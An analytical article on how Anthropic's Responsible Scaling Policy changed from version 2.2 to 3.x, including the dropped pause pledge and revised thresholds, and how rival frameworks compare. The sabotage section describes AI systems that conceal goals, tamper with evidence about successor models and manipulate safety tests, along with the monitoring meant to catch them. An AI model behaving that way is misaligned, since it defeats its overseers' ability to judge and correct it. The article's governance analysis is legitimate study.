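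Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross these thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states in that time without a pause or something equally drastic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he maintained that the company had not made any unreasonable calls. This is a serious weakness in the design, because a stricter consequence for crossing a threshold gave the company more reason to find that a model fell short of it, and no outsider had to agree.

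There was little hard evidence to check such a finding against. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reported Opus 4.6's own estimate that it would have sped up AI progress by about 9 percent, compared with the threshold of 100 percent. Mowshowitz expected the real figure to be higher, though a model's guess about its own usefulness is weak evidence either way.

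Mowshowitz argued that, for outsiders, the main point of the safety levels had been to commit Anthropic to taking the promised steps even when they proved expensive, or at least to admitting that it hadn't. He criticized version 3.0 for requiring only a safety case that convinces the company itself, which a company can always produce if enough is at stake. Critics had made much the same complaint about version 2.0, sixteen months before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

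### Did the pledge ever stop a model?

There is no public evidence that the pledge ever made Anthropic pause. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards running when it launched Opus 4, and it never declared that a model had crossed a threshold for which it lacked the safeguards. The work on the classifiers may have affected release dates, but Anthropic has not reported a delay from it. The pledge did lead Anthropic to build protections that it might otherwise have neglected, at a level where they were practical. At the next level, keeping the pledge could have meant stopping for years, and Anthropic replaced the policy before it had to choose between stopping and breaking the pledge. Anthropic did delay pretraining in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge.

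## What did version 3.0 change?

Anthropic rewrote the policy for version 3.0 instead of editing version 2.2, so the changes are hard to trace. It offers marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the small revisions after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself, which the changelog covers in two sentences. The differences below come from comparing the texts of 2.2 and 3.0 directly.

| Provision | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Result |
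|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledge | No training or deployment above a threshold without the required safeguards | No general promise to stop; a few promises to delay depend on competitors | Removed |
| Doubtful cases | A model counts as over the threshold unless Anthropic can show it is well below | Anthropic states whether it believes a model has crossed | Removed |
| Higher ASL tiers | ASL-4 expected for the two most serious thresholds | No numbered level above ASL-3 | Removed |
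| Security against most non-state attackers | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3 | Kept |
| Security against states | Required for a dramatic speed-up of AI research, expected for help to state weapons programs | Recommended to the whole industry, at roughly RAND SL4 | Weakened |
| Deployment safeguards, known weapons | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3 | Kept |
| Deployment safeguards, novel weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3, over more uses | Weakened |
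| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of both weapons thresholds | No threshold | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Continuing study, no threshold | No commitment | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Part of a threshold for AI research | A threshold of its own | New |
| Reports | Capability and Safeguards Reports on particular models | Regular Risk Reports and a Roadmap of goals | New |
| Pause exercises, notice to the US government | Required | No commitment | Removed |
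| Officer, staff complaints, yearly outside review | Required | Required | Kept |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the policy's starting point has changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had nothing equivalent. Under version 3.0, it begins with the safeguards it already has and will add the more demanding ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Both versions let Anthropic go ahead in a reckless industry, but version 2.2 required it to invoke a clause first, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue and explain itself in the next Risk Report.

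Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even the promises it makes regardless of what rivals do. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that the new policy requires nothing before a model's release. That is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But the policy no longer sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

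### A table with three columns

Most of the new policy's substance is in a table with a row for each kind of danger. From left to right, the columns give the capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan, and the industry-wide recommendation.

The promises in the middle column vary in strength. According to a footnote, the column only summarizes commitments Anthropic has made elsewhere. Some come from the policy itself, such as the promise to keep the ASL-3 protections. Others come from the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic can miss or change.

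Anthropic says it will use the right column to guide its planning and lobbying. It would like outside bodies, probably backed by national regulation, to decide which developers must meet the recommendations and whether they have. Countries would align their standards of evidence so that developers could not gain from the laxest one. Until then, auditors and standards organizations could do some of this work voluntarily.

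Mowshowitz finds the split between the two columns odd, because if the right column describes what it would take to keep the world safe, then a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough. In the middle column, Anthropic says it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons.

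### What counts as a strong argument

Every recommendation in the right column is for developers to make a "strong argument", the standard that replaced lists of controls. For each kind of danger, the policy specifies what the developer has to show and which attackers it has to consider, but lets the developer choose the methods.

Anthropic had used arguments of this kind since version 2.0, but they did not address the risk itself until version 3.0. Under version 2.2, Anthropic only had to argue that a model was well below a threshold or that its safeguards met a set standard. The ASL-3 deployment standard had seven criteria, including layered defenses, tests by people trying to break them, and a quick response to successful attacks.

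Anthropic explains in an appendix that lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a list makes sense when people understand the measures well, as they do to some extent with ASL-3, which is already running. For more capable models, Karnofsky does not think anyone can yet name the alignment technique or security controls that would be enough. If governments suddenly wanted to regulate AI, Karnofsky would propose a system modeled on the FDA, the US drug regulator, in which developers could make their own case that the risks were low, as long as they covered certain topics.

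Unlike a drug company applying for approval, Anthropic for now judges its own arguments. Mowshowitz points out that a reader who trusts Anthropic with this might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He admits that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it, but thinks that without a trusted judge the requirements need to be more concrete. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies do the judging, but none has that role yet. In the meantime, it has promised to meet the "strong argument" standard itself only in some of the situations that depend on its competitors.

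### Amateurs and known weapons

The row on "non-novel" weapons covers help for people with basic technical training, much as version 2.2 did. Anthropic has added that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has also dropped its description of how to measure the help. That description compared what an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no expertise, could do with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023.

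Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for this row. The filters must be at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. Anthropic will continue to vet users who need exemptions from the filters, pay people who find jailbreaks, and gather intelligence on attackers. "Specifics may change," but the protection as a whole must not get weaker, and Anthropic will describe changes in its Risk Reports.

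This commitment applies whatever other companies do, but it is harder to check than the old one. Version 2.2 set out the criteria for ASL-3 at length and required the chief executive and the officer to review and approve the safeguards again at least once a year. Version 3.0 does not repeat the criteria, so outsiders have no written standard in the current policy for judging whether Anthropic's present measures are as good as its earlier ones.

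Anthropic's own security plan for this row appears stricter than its advice to the industry. It recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of model weights, such as central control over the software on company machines. These precautions sound closer to the old ASL-2 baseline than to ASL-3.

### Expert teams and new weapons

The row on novel weapons best shows what Anthropic gave up. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can seriously help a moderately funded team of trained biologists create a pathogen that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

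Version 2.2 had a threshold for help of this kind to state programs with moderate resources. Anthropic defined it as enabling a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to approach the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons program. If the model in the example could do this, the old policy would have worked as follows:

1. Anthropic would test the model. If it could not show that the model was well short of the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed.
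2. It would need to describe the safeguards for the threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. It expected these to be the ASL-4 standards for both deployment and security, which it had not written.
3. It could not deploy the model, or even store it, with only ASL-3 safeguards, because ASL-3 was sufficient only for models well below the next thresholds.

In practice, Anthropic would have had to build the new safeguards, stop, or use the escape clause. Version 2.2 also allowed temporary measures when safeguards were late, but the rules for those measures referred only to ASL-3, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic could have relied on them at this level.

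Under version 3.0, Anthropic can release the model, but it must apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. For example, its filters would have to cover more of the ways a skilled team might work toward such a weapon. Anthropic must also identify the most worrying paths to an attack, write recommendations on how to detect and respond to them early, and share these with policymakers. In its next Risk Report, it must discuss whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold and whether the company is meeting the recommended standard.

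That standard is much higher. Meeting it would take safeguards that even a well-funded, well-staffed group would be unlikely to get around reliably, whether by jailbreaking the model or by stealing or altering its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security close to RAND SL4. The exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of regulation, so an international agreement could make the standard easier to meet. This level of security was effectively a condition for Anthropic to go ahead, and it is now a recommendation.

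Using ASL-3 as the minimum here has another problem. Version 2.2 did not require ASL-3 security to stop about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or states that specifically targeted Anthropic. It could leave these attackers out because further tests were supposed to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A model that has crossed the novel-weapons threshold might well increase that ability. The reason for leaving them out would then no longer apply, but Anthropic would have no firm duty to protect the weights against them.

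### How version 3.3 redrew the threshold

Anthropic redefined this threshold three months later, on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets it only if it can stand in for the human experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

The test in the current policy is whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top international programs could, with the model's help, carry out the whole project, from designing a chemical or biological agent to testing, preparing and spreading it. The test also requires that, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

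The new definition in version 3.3 is broader in that the weapon only has to threaten damage comparable to COVID-19's, while version 3.0 required far more damage than COVID-19 caused. But the model has to provide a more specific kind of help. Under version 2.2, substantially speeding up an existing weapons program could count. Under version 3.0, any significant help to a capable team could count if the weapon was terrible enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways it could help.

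After the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is close to the help version 3.0 described, though the older definition also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 2.2's wording, that much doubt might have been enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

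Anthropic later decided that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of replacing rare experts.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, discusses how much this verdict depended on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for the threshold was an RNA sequence design task that it introduced with Opus 4.8 in May. They say Anthropic assesses whether a model can meaningfully speed up expert researchers as well as replace them, which would make the testing somewhat broader than the definition.

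One point in the change's favor is that Anthropic is under less pressure to find that a model falls short of the threshold. Crossing it would now mean wider filters and some policy advice, so the company can be more candid about a model's abilities. For the same reason, a finding that a model has crossed the threshold matters less to anyone who was counting on it to trigger a pause.

### Sabotage

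Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for sabotage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. The threshold applies once it is plausible that such a system could make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. In the near term, Anthropic is mainly concerned with systems inside AI companies. These systems might also tamper with evidence about whether their successors are safe. Later, the threshold might also apply to systems in governments.

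Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to write a case about the risks from misaligned goals once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The new threshold depends on what a system has access to and how much people rely on it, so Anthropic no longer has to decide whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

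Anthropic's plan is mostly to report. It will describe its systems' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall level of risk. The recommendation asks for a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind. At first the argument can be simple and rest largely on what the systems are unable to do. As they improve, it will probably need some combination of these:

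- Limits on what AI systems can reach inside the company, and reviews of the code they write.
- Tests showing that they could not commit irreversible sabotage, which would usually mean sabotage that nobody notices.
- Monitoring or restriction of how the company uses them.
- Evidence that they do not tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage the people they work for.

Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but warns that future systems may be increasingly able to detect tests and manipulate them. Mowshowitz welcomes the new category and thinks the measures would be strong if Anthropic required them, but was unsure whether "sabotage" included an AI system escaping human control or taking control itself. The row is now titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in the current policy. That sounds broader, but the harm it describes is still sabotage.

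### What Anthropic dropped without explanation

Both weapons thresholds in version 2.2 covered nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Version 3.0 has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic gives no reason for the change in the policy, the changelog or the announcement. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think nuclear and radiological weapons are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Since a nuclear weapon could cause one, the reasoning would have to be that a model can add little to a weapons program. That may be right, but Anthropic has not argued it publicly.

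Version 3.0 also removed cyberattacks from the policy. They never had a threshold, but Anthropic had promised to keep studying whether they needed one, to test models for the relevant skills, and to consider restricting access to models with advanced skills. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI and Google still treated cyberattacks as a core risk, and wondered whether Anthropic had dropped the category because its models would pass every test. Anthropic still tests models for these skills, and reported that Mythos 5 was the most capable it had evaluated. In a later post, Mowshowitz said he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough for this policy, but still thought Anthropic had to deal with them in practice.

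Version 3.0 no longer requires Anthropic to run pause exercises, which under version 2.2 were part of a wider set of drills covering security breaches and severe jailbreaks. It also drops the duty to notify the US government about models that need stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz worries that a company that has not kept up its ability to pause may not consider pausing at all. The exercises would have required few resources compared with a pause, and Anthropic could have kept them without promising ever to pause.

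### What stayed the same

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards. The ASL-3 filters, access controls and security measures all remained in place the day after the rewrite, but the commitment to add stronger safeguards later became weaker.

Much of the internal oversight also survived. Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the job description has narrowed from reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy, under version 2.2 to implementing the policy. Anthropic still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. An outside reviewer still checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

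The channels for staff complaints have improved. Employees can now choose to report to someone other than the officer, and the board receives a quarterly update on these complaints, whether or not they turn out to be justified. In February 2026, Anthropic also expanded its internal rules on complaints, adding a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It published the rules in March. The public may hear less, however. Anthropic had promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible violations, but now says only that it "may" give public notice of a confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk.

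### Would anyone notice the danger rising?

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* relays comments about the new policy that Chris Painter, the director of METR, made to *TIME*. Painter liked the emphasis on openly reporting risks and on safety goals that the public can check, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed threshold that requires a response, each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the danger can become severe without the company ever being forced to stop and take notice.

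Anthropic said in its announcement that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", which made them too unclear to serve as warnings. It gave biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

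Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough to keep companies from creating serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He expects a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and thinks a company that stopped alone during that time would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

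This is a good argument against expecting a threshold to persuade the rest of the world, but a weaker one against using a threshold to control Anthropic. The old policy's rule for ambiguous cases was to assume the worst, and it worked for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A threshold can still be useful when it's unclear whether a model has crossed it, as long as doubt is enough to trigger a response. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept most of its thresholds in some form but dropped that rule and most of the consequences of crossing a threshold.

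Risk Reports could still serve as a warning, since Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report would have the same effect as a pause if Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high and then defended releasing the model anyway. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act.

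## When would Anthropic or its rivals still hold back?

Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model in two situations, and both depend on its competitors. The promises are in Appendix A of version 3.0, along with a weaker one to match other companies' better safeguards. Anthropic has kept the same three scenarios in version 3.4, the current text:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
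- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge, and will delay development and deployment until it can.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or cost, or less. It will make "a significant effort" to do as well, but "will not necessarily delay" anything.

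The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. Neither promise would cover a model that could help a team of biologists start a new kind of pandemic but did little to speed up AI research, even if Anthropic were years ahead or all its rivals had excellent safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition further. If AI progress overall is steady or slowing, a model does not count as highly capable merely because progress would be much slower without it.

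### Four cases

The table assumes that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has good evidence about its rivals.

| | All close rivals are careful | At least one is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic clearly ahead** | Delay until it can make a strong argument or loses its lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument or loses its lead |
| **Rivals level or close behind** | Delay until it matches their protection | No delay promised |

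For example, Anthropic and two rivals might each be about three months from such a model, with strong safeguards at one rival and almost none at the other. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. It would have to make a serious effort to match any of the careful rival's safeguards that it could adopt at a similar cost, and it would have to explain its decision in a Risk Report.

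If Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to wait, so the effect is the same as if a rival were careless. This may happen often, since Anthropic warns in the appendix that in many cases it won't know enough to say whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

When Anthropic is ahead, the size of its lead limits how long it would delay. If it stopped to work on safeguards with a four-month lead, a rival might catch up in about four months, and Anthropic could then continue whether or not the safeguards were ready. A few months of safety work could still be valuable, but the promise doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will finish the safeguards. The policy also doesn't say how many months count as a significant lead, which had become a practical question by late 2026.

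### Going ahead because others have

When a careless rival is close, Anthropic would probably defend going ahead by arguing that its own marginal risk is small. It has extra duties if it uses this argument. If it decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, its Risk Report must also cover:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', now and in the future;
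- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or building better ones, including for safety research and its influence on policy;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trustees therefore have a veto in the case where the company has not promised to delay.

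The rule has two weaknesses. First, the policy does not define what counts as a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, also interprets the policy. The officer therefore has a large say in whether a decision needs further approval. Second, the rule applies only to Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, the board and the trust do not have to approve its analysis of that model's risks.

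Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could instead require its board to approve deploying any model above a certain capability level. That would be easier to enforce because it would not depend on how the company justified its decision.

### Free to pause, but not obliged to

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still hold back a model in cases the appendix does not cover, and that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic explained in its update log that this was already true of version 3.0.

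The note doesn't add an obligation. Any company is free to stop its own work, and Anthropic did not name a danger that would lead it to stop or promise to explain a decision not to stop. Still, an employee who wants a pause can now cite the policy's statement that leaders would take the idea seriously. Anthropic's voluntary delay of pretraining in November 2026 also suggests that it meant what it wrote.

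Karnofsky has said that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, which a private document of his describes, but he has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. Too much would depend on the politics of the time and on whom the evidence of danger would convince. This is a reason not to write a binding rule, but not a reason to keep the document private. If Anthropic published even a rough version and those circumstances arose, outsiders could ask why it wasn't pausing.

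### Judging the competition

Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead and whether its rivals are careful, and no outsider has to confirm its answers. It has a commercial interest in both answers, since either could require a costly delay. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about the new policy's transparency measures, saying Anthropic will in effect "be grading its own homework".

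Another problem is that the scenario about careful competitors requires "all" of them to be careful, so a single careless company near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, even if every other developer has excellent safeguards. In its introduction to the policy, Anthropic warns that if careful developers paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Appendix A doesn't prevent this, because the least careful developer determines whether Anthropic has to wait for better safeguards.

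Version 3.0 makes both problems worse because it starts from weaker requirements. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, those requirements now apply, whereas under version 2.2 the strict ones would have stayed in force.

Karnofsky replies that firmer promises would be unwise because rivals are hard to observe. Anthropic often can't tell what safeguards another company has or how capable its models are, especially those it is still training or using only internally. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had positive evidence that its rivals were careless, it might be forced into a very damaging pause that nobody thought was good for the company or the world. Karnofsky sees the scenarios mainly as a statement of intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

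Karnofsky does think they could matter more if companies began proving to one another that their models were safe. If Anthropic had strong evidence that its AI systems would not turn against people, he expects it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately. If other companies did the same, each would have a good reason to keep up with the others.

Rivals' safeguards are hard to observe, which is a good reason not to make a rigid promise to pause, but also a reason to distrust marginal-risk arguments. If Anthropic can't see those safeguards well enough to promise a pause, it will also struggle to show that its own model adds little to the danger.

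Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explained the difficulty a few months before the rewrite. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a competitor has to establish three things:

1. **The competitor's model is as dangerous as the company thinks.** Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A competitor's published results may come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do.
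2. **The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.** Companies keep some protections secret, and an outsider who only uses the model may not notice others. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods.
3. **Relaxing its own safeguards would not noticeably increase the total risk.** Some risks grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

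Even if a company gets all this right, small increases in risk can add up as one developer after another relaxes its safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that such comparisons with competitors are unusual in other industries. An aviation company, for example, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How the rivals' policies compare

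Like Anthropic, several other developers take their competitors into account. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks did so, explicitly or implicitly: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The most detailed provisions outside Anthropic are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

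| | What can justify weaker safeguards | What the company must disclose | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, version 3.4** | A marginal-risk argument for going ahead | How it compares with rivals, in a public Risk Report that it may redact | Delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| **OpenAI, version 2** | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The change, and information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
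| **Google DeepMind, version 3.1** | Similar models elsewhere with weaker protection | No public notice of the change | No explicit promise to halt training |

**OpenAI** defines two main levels of danger. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one could create a new kind of danger. For example, a model would be Critical for AI research if it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

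If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old escape clause, which Anthropic could use when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, but they still let OpenAI set its standard relative to that of a less careful competitor.

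Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models. This step doesn't carry the same conditions about public acknowledgment, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without an announcement.

OpenAI's promise to halt is much closer to Anthropic's old pledge than to Appendix A. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and it does not depend on OpenAI being ahead. OpenAI can end the halt by working out what safeguards a Critical model needs, but it must then apply them during development. The clause about competitors also covers Critical models, so what rivals do can still affect the promise.

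**Google DeepMind** compares its models with competitors' as a routine part of its assessment, not as an exception. Before releasing a model that could help someone do serious harm, it considers what similar public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models have few safeguards. The company does not list competitors' models among the factors for judging the danger that a model will act against human wishes.

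It can also accept weaker protection for model weights if similar models elsewhere are no better protected. Google DeepMind recommends RAND SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its teams trying to improve AI, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic makes much the same argument about its industry-wide recommendations.

Google DeepMind does not release a model outside the company until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This could hold back a release, but the company can keep developing a model without most of the safeguards against misuse. It "aims" to inform the relevant governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with, but it doesn't promise to tell the public.

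**Meta, Microsoft and Amazon** mostly use comparisons earlier in the process, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In the frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophe. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon similarly compared a model with publicly available research and tools, which might include other models.

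This approach makes any loosening harder to see. OpenAI has to announce when it lowers a requirement because of a rival. But if a company decides that its model never reached the threshold because similar models already exist, it has no requirement to lower, so it has nothing to announce. The comparisons can also reinforce one another. Meta weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, as long as the model falls below Meta's highest risk level. If Meta releases a model with few safeguards, other companies can cite it as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

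**xAI** also has a published policy, one of the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Williams and colleagues included xAI in their survey but did not name it among the companies that take competitors into account.

### Has anyone followed Anthropic?

Other developers have previously made similar changes soon after Anthropic did. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024. By the end of April 2025, all five other companies had published provisions for comparing their models with existing ones, according to Williams and colleagues. The timing doesn't prove they were copying Anthropic, especially since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks. But OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's.

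Williams and Freund worried that the same thing would happen after version 3.0, with other companies using it as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports or the Roadmap. They wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. Neither of the two major revisions made or planned since then shows clear influence from Anthropic's rewrite.

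Google DeepMind published a new version of its own safety framework about seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. A footnote links to Anthropic's page of policy updates, along with documents from METR, OpenAI and others, but Google DeepMind does not discuss the end of the pause pledge. It argues that some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them. It had made a similar point before the rewrite, in February 2025, when it wrote that its own adoption of such measures might depend on whether others did the same.

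A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the revised framework an improvement overall. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security against misuse and began tracking some less severe dangers. These changes don't suggest that the company was using Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to do less. The commentary also criticizes the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgment.

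OpenAI initially kept its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August, OpenAI paused some work and slowed down a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

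OpenAI treated a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a separate warning about the growing risks. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, which required about 20 percent extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

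On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI still had a promise to halt at the Critical level, and it stopped some of its work when it thought a model might have reached that level. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Karnofsky did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The evidence is limited because the breach gave OpenAI another reason to stop.

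OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's new safeguards to Astra and the breach. The rewrite is a better test of Anthropic's influence than anything Google DeepMind has changed, because OpenAI has a promise to halt, which it could keep or drop.

By December, OpenAI was arguing for rules that would apply to everyone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI said it had paused both training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It did not specify where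 the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

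## Why did Anthropic say it dropped the pledge, and does the case hold?

On the day of the rewrite, leading figures at Anthropic defended the end of the pledge in the company's announcement, an interview Jared Kaplan gave to *TIME*, and Karnofsky's essay, which he wrote in a personal capacity. The three accounts emphasize different reasons.

In the announcement, Anthropic blames a combination of circumstances. The evidence of danger was too unclear to persuade outsiders, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company would find the old policy's higher requirements very hard to meet. Kaplan stressed competition, telling *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its rivals raced ahead. Karnofsky mainly objected to the design of the old policy, which he thought was already distorting Anthropic's safety work. He had concluded some time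 earlier that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and he didn't think the risk from current models had become high. He was enthusiastic about the change, which some other supporters accepted with regret.

Anthropic and Karnofsky also disagree about what kind of problem the company faces. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", meaning that everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Karnofsky doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A credible offer to stop if others stop might lead to an agreement if Anthropic is right, but if Karnofsky is right, some rivals would refuse any such offer and only governments could hold them back.

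### If only one company stops

The argument about competitors rests on five claims:

- The total danger depends on what all the leading developers do.
- If Anthropic stopped, less careful rivals would carry on.
- A long stop would cost Anthropic its place among the leaders.
- Outside that group, it could do much less for safety.
- The good it can do as a leader outweighs the danger its own models add.

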